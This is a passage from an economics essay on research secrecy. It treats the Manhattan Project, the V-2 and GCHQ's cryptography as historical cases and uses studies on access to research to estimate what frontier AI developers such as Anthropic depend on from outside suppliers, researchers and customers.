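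Britain's growth sped up while the bans were in force, though the country never came close to producing half of world output. The bans probably contributed little to this growth. Britain stayed ahead for decades after repealing them, and it depended on trade throughout, importing all its raw cotton and selling about half of its cotton goods abroad.

Unwritten skill may have protected Britain's lead better than the law did. Epstein (2006) quotes a French official, Trudaine de Montigny, who wrote in 1762 that crafts never pass between nations in writing, because people can learn them only by watching and practising. Other countries therefore had to hire British workers or train their own, and either took years. Germany and the United States caught up late in the nineteenth century, partly in newer industries, such as synthetic dyes and electrical equipment, where they had made many of the advances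 themselves.

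## Secret state projects and the economies that supplied them

Murano's glassmakers and Britain's cotton spinners guarded their methods so that they could sell what they made. Governments have also paid for secret work whose results they never meant to sell. The largest such effort, the Manhattan Project, built the first atomic bombs. The project kept its findings secret but drew people, materials and ideas from much of the world, so its secrecy was selective and it was far from autarkic.

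### What the Manhattan Project took from outside

The underlying physics was public. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split roughly in half when neutrons hit them. Niels Bohr brought the news to American physicists in January 1939. By March 1940 two American teams had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a light form (isotope) that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, physicists could publish such results until Vannevar Bush, the head of a new government research committee, blocked further articles on uranium after June 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on the subject, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

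Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from the committee that oversaw uranium research, but in 1941 he put Enrico Fermi, an Italian, in charge of its theoretical studies. That July, American advisers still could not promise any immediate use for uranium. Days later Bush received a British draft report estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The report built on the work of two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Gosling credits it with turning the American effort around. Britain later sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site.

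The Manhattan Project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Construction workers left so often that it took about 485,000 people to finish the bombs by August 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63% of this, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists did the most secret work of designing the bombs, took only 4%. Spies could steal the design, but the Soviet Union still had to build the factories, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that its bomb took about 600,000 people even with stolen plans.

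About two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's uranium came from the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière had mined it mainly for radium, which was used in cancer treatment and luminous paint. In 1940 its director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island to keep it away from Germany. The National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York* describes how he then tried to sell it to the American government. Soon after Pearl Harbor, a State Department official approached him about cobalt but ignored his suggestion to buy uranium too, probably because the official knew nothing of the bomb research. The project bought the ore only in the autumn of 1942, after Sengier asked for a licence to send some of it to Canada. American uranium was also a by-product. The geologist William Chenoweth reports that the project got 2.7 million pounds of uranium oxide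 from vanadium mills on the Colorado Plateau, mostly by reprocessing their waste.

Separating uranium-235 took most of the electricity. One method sent charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In 1940 a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The Oak Ridge plant used hundreds of larger machines, whose magnets would have needed huge amounts of copper. The rest of the war effort needed that copper, so the project borrowed silver from the Treasury instead, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks*. The Treasury lent 14,700 tons and got back all but 67 tons after the war, according to the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past*. The project also had to compete for ordinary supplies, and the Manhattan District's official history has a volume on how the project won priority for them.

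Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, used national records to calculate that Oak Ridge consumed about 0.9% of American electricity in August 1945, the peak month. Many accounts, including editions of Gosling's history, put the share at a seventh. Reed suspects that the original claim confused the country with the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public power company, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of that company's capacity. The company was already building dams quickly, largely to supply aluminium plants, and its capacity rose by two-thirds between November 1942 and August 1945.

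Industrial firms supplied skills that the physicists lacked. DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran another. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor shut down within hours of reaching high power because xenon, a waste product of the reaction, absorbed neutrons. DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for about a third more uranium than the physicists had asked for, and filling the extra space let the reactor run at full power.

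At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 0.2% of the American labour force and used 0.9% of the country's electricity. It cost around 0.6% of American war spending. Britain's economy was about a fifth as large, so the same project would have taken roughly five times the share. Britain had the clearest early plan for a bomb, but Gosling writes that it lacked the resources to build one while fighting for survival. Scarcities also held back the Japanese effort. German scientists had discovered fission, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy, so lack of resources only partly explains Germany's failure to build a bomb.

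### A four-year lead in one weapon

The American lead ended with the Soviet test of August 1949. It was so short partly because the project's foreign help included Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British scientists and passed the plutonium bomb's design to Moscow.

The lead in atomic weapons did little for American growth. The Manhattan Project sold nothing, and its plants were of little use for anything but bombs. The United States already had by far the world's largest economy in 1945, and its share of world output fell over the next four years as its war production ended and Europe and Japan rebuilt. It also couldn't quickly turn the design into a large arsenal, and in 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs. The United States did not try to use even this small arsenal to force other countries to submit, so the case doesn't show whether that would have worked.

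### The V-2 in a blockaded economy

Germany's V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, shows how heavily a secret project can burden a country with little to spare. Army engineers led by Wernher von Braun first flew it successfully in October 1942, and Germany began firing it at Paris and London in September 1944. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that the programme cost about half a billion dollars, a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project, but was about as large a burden on the smaller German economy.

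When Germany built the V-2 missile, the Allied blockade had cut the country off from most overseas supplies. The missile's designers used mostly steel because aircraft makers needed the aluminium. The V-2 burned alcohol distilled largely from potatoes, and by a common estimate each launch used 30 tonnes of them when food was scarce. Concentration camp prisoners assembled the missiles in tunnels, and more people died making the V-2 than died in its attacks. Germany fired about 3,000, each with a warhead of roughly a tonne, for a total of about the tonnage that British bombers dropped in one or two of their heaviest raids.

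The V-2's engineers had done what they set out to do, and no other country had such a missile. But Germany lost the war eight months after the first attacks, and the United States and the Soviet Union took the remaining missiles, the drawings and many of the engineers.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

A secret project is far easier to hide when it needs no factory. In the late 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute keys, the secret settings that let two people read each other's coded messages. If 1,000 people all want to write privately to one another, they need 499,500 keys, and someone has to deliver each one safely. James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed like many others that no code could work without a shared secret.

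A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. It proposed that a person receiving a phone call add noise to the line so that eavesdroppers could not hear the caller. The receiver could then subtract the noise because they had made it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that he asked himself in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and proved within minutes that it was possible in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970 but could not find a practical method, which he blamed on his weak number theory.

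For three years his colleagues could not find one either. In September 1973 GCHQ hired Clifford Cocks, who had just studied number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later a colleague mentioned the problem to him, and he solved it in half an hour (Singh 1999, *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*).

In Cocks's method, the receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power N and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. If P is 3 and Q is 5, then N is 15. A message of 2 becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. To recover the message, the receiver needs a number d such that d × N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1) × (Q − 1). Here d is 7, and 8^7, or 2,097,152, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15, which is the original message. An eavesdropper who knows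 only N has to find P and Q first, and if they are hundreds of digits long, this takes far too long.

| Idea | Written down at GCHQ | Published outside | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A working code based on two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
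| Two people agreeing on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Williamson thought of his method about two years before he wrote it down. GCHQ did not reveal any of this work until 1997, when the only part still secret was that GCHQ had made the discoveries first.

The secret was easy to keep because few people needed to know it. Cocks could tell his wife only because she worked at GCHQ too. By contrast, more than 560,000 people had left jobs on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1946, and any of them might have talked about what they had seen. But an idea that takes few resources to find is also easy to rediscover. The Americans repeated the work without uranium, silver or a leak from GCHQ.

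### Why GCHQ made little use of it

Non-secret encryption needed too much calculation for the computers of the time. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, guessed that two minicomputers would take about five minutes to agree on a 1,600-bit key. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, also blamed the cost of computing for its slow start.

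Williamson also worried that he could not prove the method was secure. In his memo, he relied on published textbooks, left one problem to somebody who knew more number theory, and admitted that he could not follow a relevant journal article. He could read the open literature, but he could not ask the people who wrote it for help without revealing what he was working on. After 1976, outside researchers could try to break the published methods and learn which ones withstood attack. One early proposal, by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, turned out to be weak.

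Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. That seems partly right, but the agency also had less to gain from it than the public did. A government can send couriers with keys to its own embassies and regiments. The method is most valuable to strangers, such as a shopper and a bank that have never met. They can use it only if both know how it works, so GCHQ could not have offered it to them without giving up the secret.

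It also earned nothing from the idea. Singh reports that Williamson wanted to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application in 1976, but his managers refused. The company that owned the Rivest, Shamir and Adleman code sold for $200 million in 1996. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked about the invention, Ellis replied, "You people did much more with it than we did."

### A longer lead in code-breaking

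American cryptographers kept a different discovery, differential cryptanalysis, secret for longer. In this technique, a code-breaker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in the same small way and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. The National Security Agency (NSA) also knew of it, though it has not said since when. IBM agreed to keep quiet because publishing the reasons for its design would have revealed the technique and ended the United States' advantage over other countries.

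Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, so the lead lasted at least 16 years. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The lead probably lasted so long because very few people outside government and IBM studied such ciphers in the 1970s. The secrecy also led many academics to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's tables of numbers, which were public but unexplained. How much the NSA gained by using the technique against foreign codes is still secret.

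### Wartime research after the secrecy ended

Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) began the serious American work on the atomic bomb and also paid universities and firms to develop radar, medicines and many other things. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat note that people who want to repeat America's wartime success often invoke the Manhattan Project instead of the much broader OSRD programme.

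Much of OSRD's work was secret until the war ended. The government then lifted most of its secrecy orders on patents, and staff of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published what they had learned in 28 volumes. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention OSRD had funded and found that the spending created clusters of high-technology research across the country, with more new firms and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Wartime research also permanently shifted American invention towards the fields OSRD had supported. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because researchers and firms attracted others.

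This is good evidence that research spending can have lasting effects on the places that receive it. It is weaker evidence about national growth, because some of the people and firms in a cluster would otherwise have worked elsewhere. It also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the later openness. Nuclear technology offers a rough comparison, since a 1946 law kept most of it secret and barred private firms from owning reactors until 1954. Firms were selling microwave ovens based on wartime radar by 1947, while the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957. However, a reactor would have taken much longer to develop than an oven even if all the research had been public.

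## Experiments and natural experiments on access to research

Radar research received government money and later became open, and Gross and Sampat could not separate the effects of funding and openness. Other economists have looked for events that changed only who could use a piece of research, such as a court striking down a patent or a war stopping foreign journals from arriving.

Secrecy can harm both the whole field and the party that keeps the secret. If a laboratory hides a method that outsiders would have improved in ten ways, the field loses the method and all ten improvements. The laboratory loses only the improvements it would have used and any income from selling or licensing the method. Most of the studies measure the field's loss, but the argument about isolated projects depends on how much the secret-keeper loses.

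Economists usually measure follow-on work, meaning later research that builds on an earlier result. They mostly do this by counting citations, which show that later work is related to the original but not how valuable it is.

### Mice, cells and German textbooks

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held the rights to certain genetically engineered mice, and its terms made them costly for academics to use. Late in the decade the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, reached agreements that eased those terms. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers linked to these mice with papers linked to other engineered mice. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) reports that citations to the first group rose by 20 to 40% relative to the second.

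Much of the increase came from people trying more varied lines of research, and openness also drew in new researchers. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, so weaker rights do not seem to have discouraged inventors. But academics who make such mice usually want publications and grants, and a company that depends on licence fees might react differently.

Published papers are of limited use to a biologist who can't get the cells from the original experiment. Biological resource centres, which MIT News calls "living libraries", store such materials and supply them to other laboratories. Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, so papers linked to a centre would probably attract more citations anyway. To avoid this bias, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied materials that moved between institutions for outside reasons, as ZEW's *Climbing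 Atop the Shoulders of Giants* explains. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) write in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* that reuse increased by "wide margins". Some of the increase may be due to quality rather than access, because the centres also certify what they supply.

Even a moderate price can keep researchers away from published work. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint science books under six-month licences. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Biasi and Moser (2021) compared citations of these books with citations of Swiss books in the same fields, chemistry and mathematics, according to their brief for the Cato Institute. Prices of the German books fell by 25% and citations rose by 67%, according to their column, quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

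Cheaper books reached more libraries, including those of poorer institutions, and citations rose most in places that had gained copies. Biasi and Moser found the same pattern in new PhDs and in patents that used knowledge from the books. The books had been openly available before, and rich universities could already afford them, so the study shows how much a field can lose when access is merely expensive.

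### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its gene sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, began its own sequencing in 1999 and released a draft genome in 2001. Some gene sequences were at first available only from Celera, but the public project had resequenced all of those genes by 2003. Until then, academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research but could not pass it on. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence.

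Williams compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3% of Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. These differences arose partly because the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first. After allowing for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams estimated that Celera's hold on the genes had reduced follow-on work by 20 to 30%.

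When a Celera gene entered the public domain, the number of papers about it rose at once and stayed higher. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Researchers were soon publishing equally often about both groups, but knowledge about the second group stayed behind. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions setting research back by one year. That resembles a one-time loss of income more than a lasting fall in growth, although a company that kept producing new secrets would keep causing new delays.

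After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, a change many observers attributed to the competition. So the figures do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, later found a different result for gene patents. They used records of successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on follow-on work. One possible explanation is that anybody could read a gene patent without agreeing to anything, and could perhaps ignore it, while Celera required people to accept its conditions before seeing the data. If so, restrictions on access do more harm than rights that owners must enforce afterwards.

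### Patents that lost their force

Galasso and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied the effect of patent rights using the random assignment of judges at the American court that hears patent appeals. Some of these judges are more willing than others to invalidate patents. A simple comparison of valid and invalid patents would be a poor measure of the effect, because invalid patents are often weak ones. The sample covered 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents between 1983 and 2008, according to Written Description (2013), a law blog.

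Galasso and Schankerman found that invalidating a patent in court raised later citations to it by 50% on average. The increase occurred in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The entire increase came from patents owned by large firms, and small firms did the extra follow-on work.

To settle an antitrust case in 1956, the American telephone monopoly, Bell, agreed to license all its existing patents without charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated that this increased follow-on work by 17%, mainly at young and small companies. In a later version, they matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other firms and found that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated telephone equipment, so a newcomer using its patents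 there would have had few customers.

These percentages can't be applied directly to secrets, because patents are published. Secrecy is worse for the field in that outsiders can't read the idea at all, but milder in that they can still use it if they discover it independently, which a patent would prevent. The Americans who reinvented GCHQ's codes, for example, were free to use them.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

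These studies all cover cases in which outsiders gained access, whereas the First World War cut access off. From 1914, scientists in Britain, France and the other Allied countries lost touch with colleagues in Germany and the other Central powers, and after the war a boycott of scientists from the defeated countries kept them apart until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, first confirmed that the war had interrupted the exchange of knowledge. Scientists cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike. The economists then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so the difference between them is a better guide to the effect of lost knowledge than the total fall in output.

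Scientists who had depended on foreign research became less productive. They produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as among those who relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, it fell most among the most prolific scientists.

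This study comes closest to measuring how a country's isolation affects its own researchers, and it agrees with the cross-country evidence that foreign research raises productivity. It probably understates the loss, because scientists who relied on home research must also have missed some foreign work. A laboratory that keeps its own results secret but reads everyone else's avoids this kind of loss unless other laboratories stop publishing too. The damage could be large even if only the best few papers became unavailable.

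### A contest in which sharing reduced effort

Boudreau and Lakhani ran a randomized experiment on TopCoder, a website that holds programming contests. They recruited 733 people and divided them at random into three groups of equal size and similar skill. Each group had two weeks to write a program that could quickly and accurately identify the gene segments making up a large number of genetic sequences. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem. An automatic test scored the programs, and everyone could see the scores, but the groups had different rules about seeing one another's code.

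One group kept its code private until the end, another made every submission visible to the rest of the group immediately, and the third kept its code private for a week and then shared everything. The prize money was the same for all three, but when code was open, half of it went to people whose earlier solutions the winners had used.

| | Private until the end | Open in the second week | Open throughout |
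|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort and variety. Only 14% of the open group entered, compared with 19% of the private group, and those who entered reported working 10 hours instead of 14. They spent much of that time on other people's code, opening about 34 earlier solutions each, and soon settled on a few promising approaches. The open group still produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the private group.

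Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from the higher score, because it comes from one artificial setting and the balance of benefits and drawbacks would differ in others. They are more confident in the trade-off between reuse and incentives, though they ran each version only once. The problem also suited sharing, because competitors could test an idea immediately and improve it in small steps. On a problem where the early leaders had chosen a poor approach, the open group might have followed them while someone in the private group found a better one.

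Easier access to DuPont's mice brought in more researchers and more variety, which seems to contradict the contest results. However, the mice were finished tools with many uses, while the contestants were sharing unfinished work with direct rivals for the same prize. The evidence therefore gives a project more reason to publish a finished tool than to publish its daily progress, especially if the project depends on the profits.

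The contest had no group in which one person could read everyone's code and keep their own private. In the open group, competitors could do this only by not submitting, which left them without a score. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that some may have delayed submissions to keep their code private. Secrecy would have deprived them of feedback, as it did Williamson at GCHQ.

### What secrecy costs the secret-keeper

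*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) is the only one of these studies that follows those who kept the secrets. During the Second World War, the American patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, and anyone who disclosed a sealed invention risked up to two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. The study compares patent owners by the share of their wartime applications that the office had sealed. It excludes the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret.

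The table shows, in percentage points, how much less likely an owner was to patent in a field after the war if the office had sealed all its wartime applications there rather than almost none. The figures allow for each owner's patenting record in the early 1930s.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
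| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |
| Contractors for OSRD, the wartime research office | +12 | +9 | +3 |

The effects on the larger owners and the contractors are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The small owners' losses were large and lasted more than a decade after the orders ended. Gross thinks it more likely that the small owners cut back their research than that they kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, because large firms are usually the ones that switch from patents to trade secrets, and large firms changed least.

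The orders did their damage largely by stopping sales. An owner could offer a sealed invention to the government, but could not disclose it to customers or license it freely. Gross searched the catalogues of DuPont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in patents from 1940 to 1945. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of the terms from sealed patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. National Cash Register also risked losing its British rights to an invention, because the American order barred it from pursuing the application it needed to keep them.

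A laboratory that keeps only some of its work secret avoids most of these losses, because it chooses what to hide and can still sell its products. Restricting access can also be profitable. Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, although everyone expected the same genes to be public by 2003. Gross notes that established firms may gain from secrecy orders, because their rivals lose access to new ideas too.

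The field's loss in Gross's study looks like a delay, as it did with Celera's genes. Among owners without a wartime research contract, sealed applications from 1945, which were secret only briefly, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The shortfall in citations was concentrated in patents that other people filed three or four years after the original, and it then faded. Contractors' inventions showed no such shortfall, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share them with military suppliers. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the total damage to American invention may have been small.

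None of this evidence measures how much a laboratory loses when it chooses secrecy and outsiders can't improve its work, but we can make a rough calculation. Suppose that other people's ideas supply 30 percentage points of the laboratory's yearly growth, and that a tenth of this contribution comes from improvements to its own discoveries. If secrecy cuts those improvements by 30%, the upper end of Williams's estimate, the laboratory loses 0.9 points of growth a year. If secrecy stops them altogether, it loses 3 points.

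For the 100-billion-dollar project with a 30-point growth advantage, losing 0.9 points adds about nine months to the 24 years it needs to catch up with the rest of the world, and losing 3 points adds about two years and eight months. The real delay would be shorter, because rivals would also go without the same improvements. The assumed tenth is a guess, and would be higher for a laboratory that made most of the discoveries in its field. The laboratory also risks losing much more if others retaliate by hiding their own work, since the remaining nine-tenths of the outside ideas supply 27 points of its growth.

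## What frontier AI developers buy from the rest of the world

Even a laboratory that publishes nothing has to buy most of what it uses. Frontier AI developers are the few companies and state laboratories that train the most capable AI models of their time. One of them, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed many of its purchases in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public.

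Anthropic's largest purchase is compute, the use of specialized chips to train and run models. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, about half of its $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

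The catch-up formula in the first section counts only value added. Subtracting compute costs alone from Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue leaves about $27 billion. The rest of the world produces about 4,700 times as much, so Anthropic would need about 28 years to match it, even growing 30 percentage points a year faster.

Most of the compute goes into research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing new ones (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). AI research therefore needs machines as well as ideas, as in one version of Rivera-Batiz and Romer's model.

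### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic rents chips mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the data centres. All three invest in Anthropic, buy its products and sell competing ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first, or learn enough about its business to compete better. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. The contract that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 let either side end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site Inter Capital.

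Anthropic spent years writing software that moves work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and the graphics processors of Nvidia and AMD, to avoid relying on one supplier. Around the end of September 2026, it also began signing leases for its own data centres. Partners will find the sites, find the power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion over five years.

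These arrangements make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies, but it still makes almost none of its own hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the four kinds of chip Anthropic uses. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*.

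### The making of one chip

Google and the American chip company Broadcom design the TPU together, using software that comes mostly from three firms. TSMC builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, in which a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second and mirrors focus the light the droplets give off. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. It delivered 44 in 2024, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

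The finished chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package, and the capacity to do this has often been scarcer than the chips themselves.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
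| Chip design | Google, Broadcom | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Many contractors | Asia and North America |

Making chips also requires raw materials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* describes how Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals while China needs Nvidia's chips, and how the US and Chinese governments both use export controls to exploit this mutual dependence.

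Anthropic has no hardware of its own that it could improve to lower these costs. It can bargain with suppliers, but they have many other customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

### Electricity

Developers measure their largest contracts in gigawatts, the power the chips will draw. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, and its agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips, according to Inter Capital. If all these chips ran at full power in the United States, they would use nearly 2% of the country's electricity, compared with the roughly 0.9% that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge used at their peak in 1945.

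The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). The agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging were holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

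A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building its own power station, but it then has to wait for gas turbines, because three companies make most of the world's large ones.

### Text, experts and users

Language models learn first from a vast amount of text that other people wrote. Much of it, but not all, is free on the internet. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded nearly half a million books from pirate libraries. That was less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Training on text also doesn't use it up, so a developer that has a book can train every later model on it.

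Expert judgement costs more to replace, because an hour an expert spends on one project can't be spent on another. Developers pay firms such as Surge AI and Mercor to find doctors, lawyers and programmers who write difficult problems and mark the models' answers. Models can generate much of their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, but a person still has to judge whether a legal brief is good.

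Users supply a third kind of data by showing where a model fails on real work. Since 2025 Anthropic has asked individual users to let it train on their conversations, but by default it does not train on what businesses send it. An isolated laboratory would lose both groups and have to guess what its models were bad at.

### Investors and customers

Before its IPO, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The November IPO raised another $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

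Even this is far less than Anthropic has promised to spend. Forlini puts its commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn at as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The two sums of cash come to $212 billion, less than 40% of the lowest figure. Customers will have to supply most of the rest, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales.

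A developer can keep its methods secret without losing sales, but if it stopped selling its models, it would soon need a government or a very patient investor to pay for its chips. The Manhattan Project, which sold nothing, cost very roughly $30 billion in today's money, less than Anthropic now spends on compute every year.

### Researchers, human and artificial

American developers have long relied on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. That supply may shrink as China offers researchers better jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese organizations now employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%.

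Researchers who stay in China still help American developers if they publish. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers, China produced 33 in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. A laboratory that stopped reading Chinese work would miss about two-fifths of the most-cited papers. The study of scientists in the First World War suggests that such a loss would do serious harm.

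AI is beginning to take over some of the researchers' work. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, published with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

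If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 35% faster, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude does help with the rest, but Anthropic has run into a similar limit in programming. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI systems that do research also need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas, so a developer that replaces people with AI depends less on immigration but more on the chipmaker TSMC. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI had caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half once the extra computing power for experiments is counted separately.

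### Better algorithms

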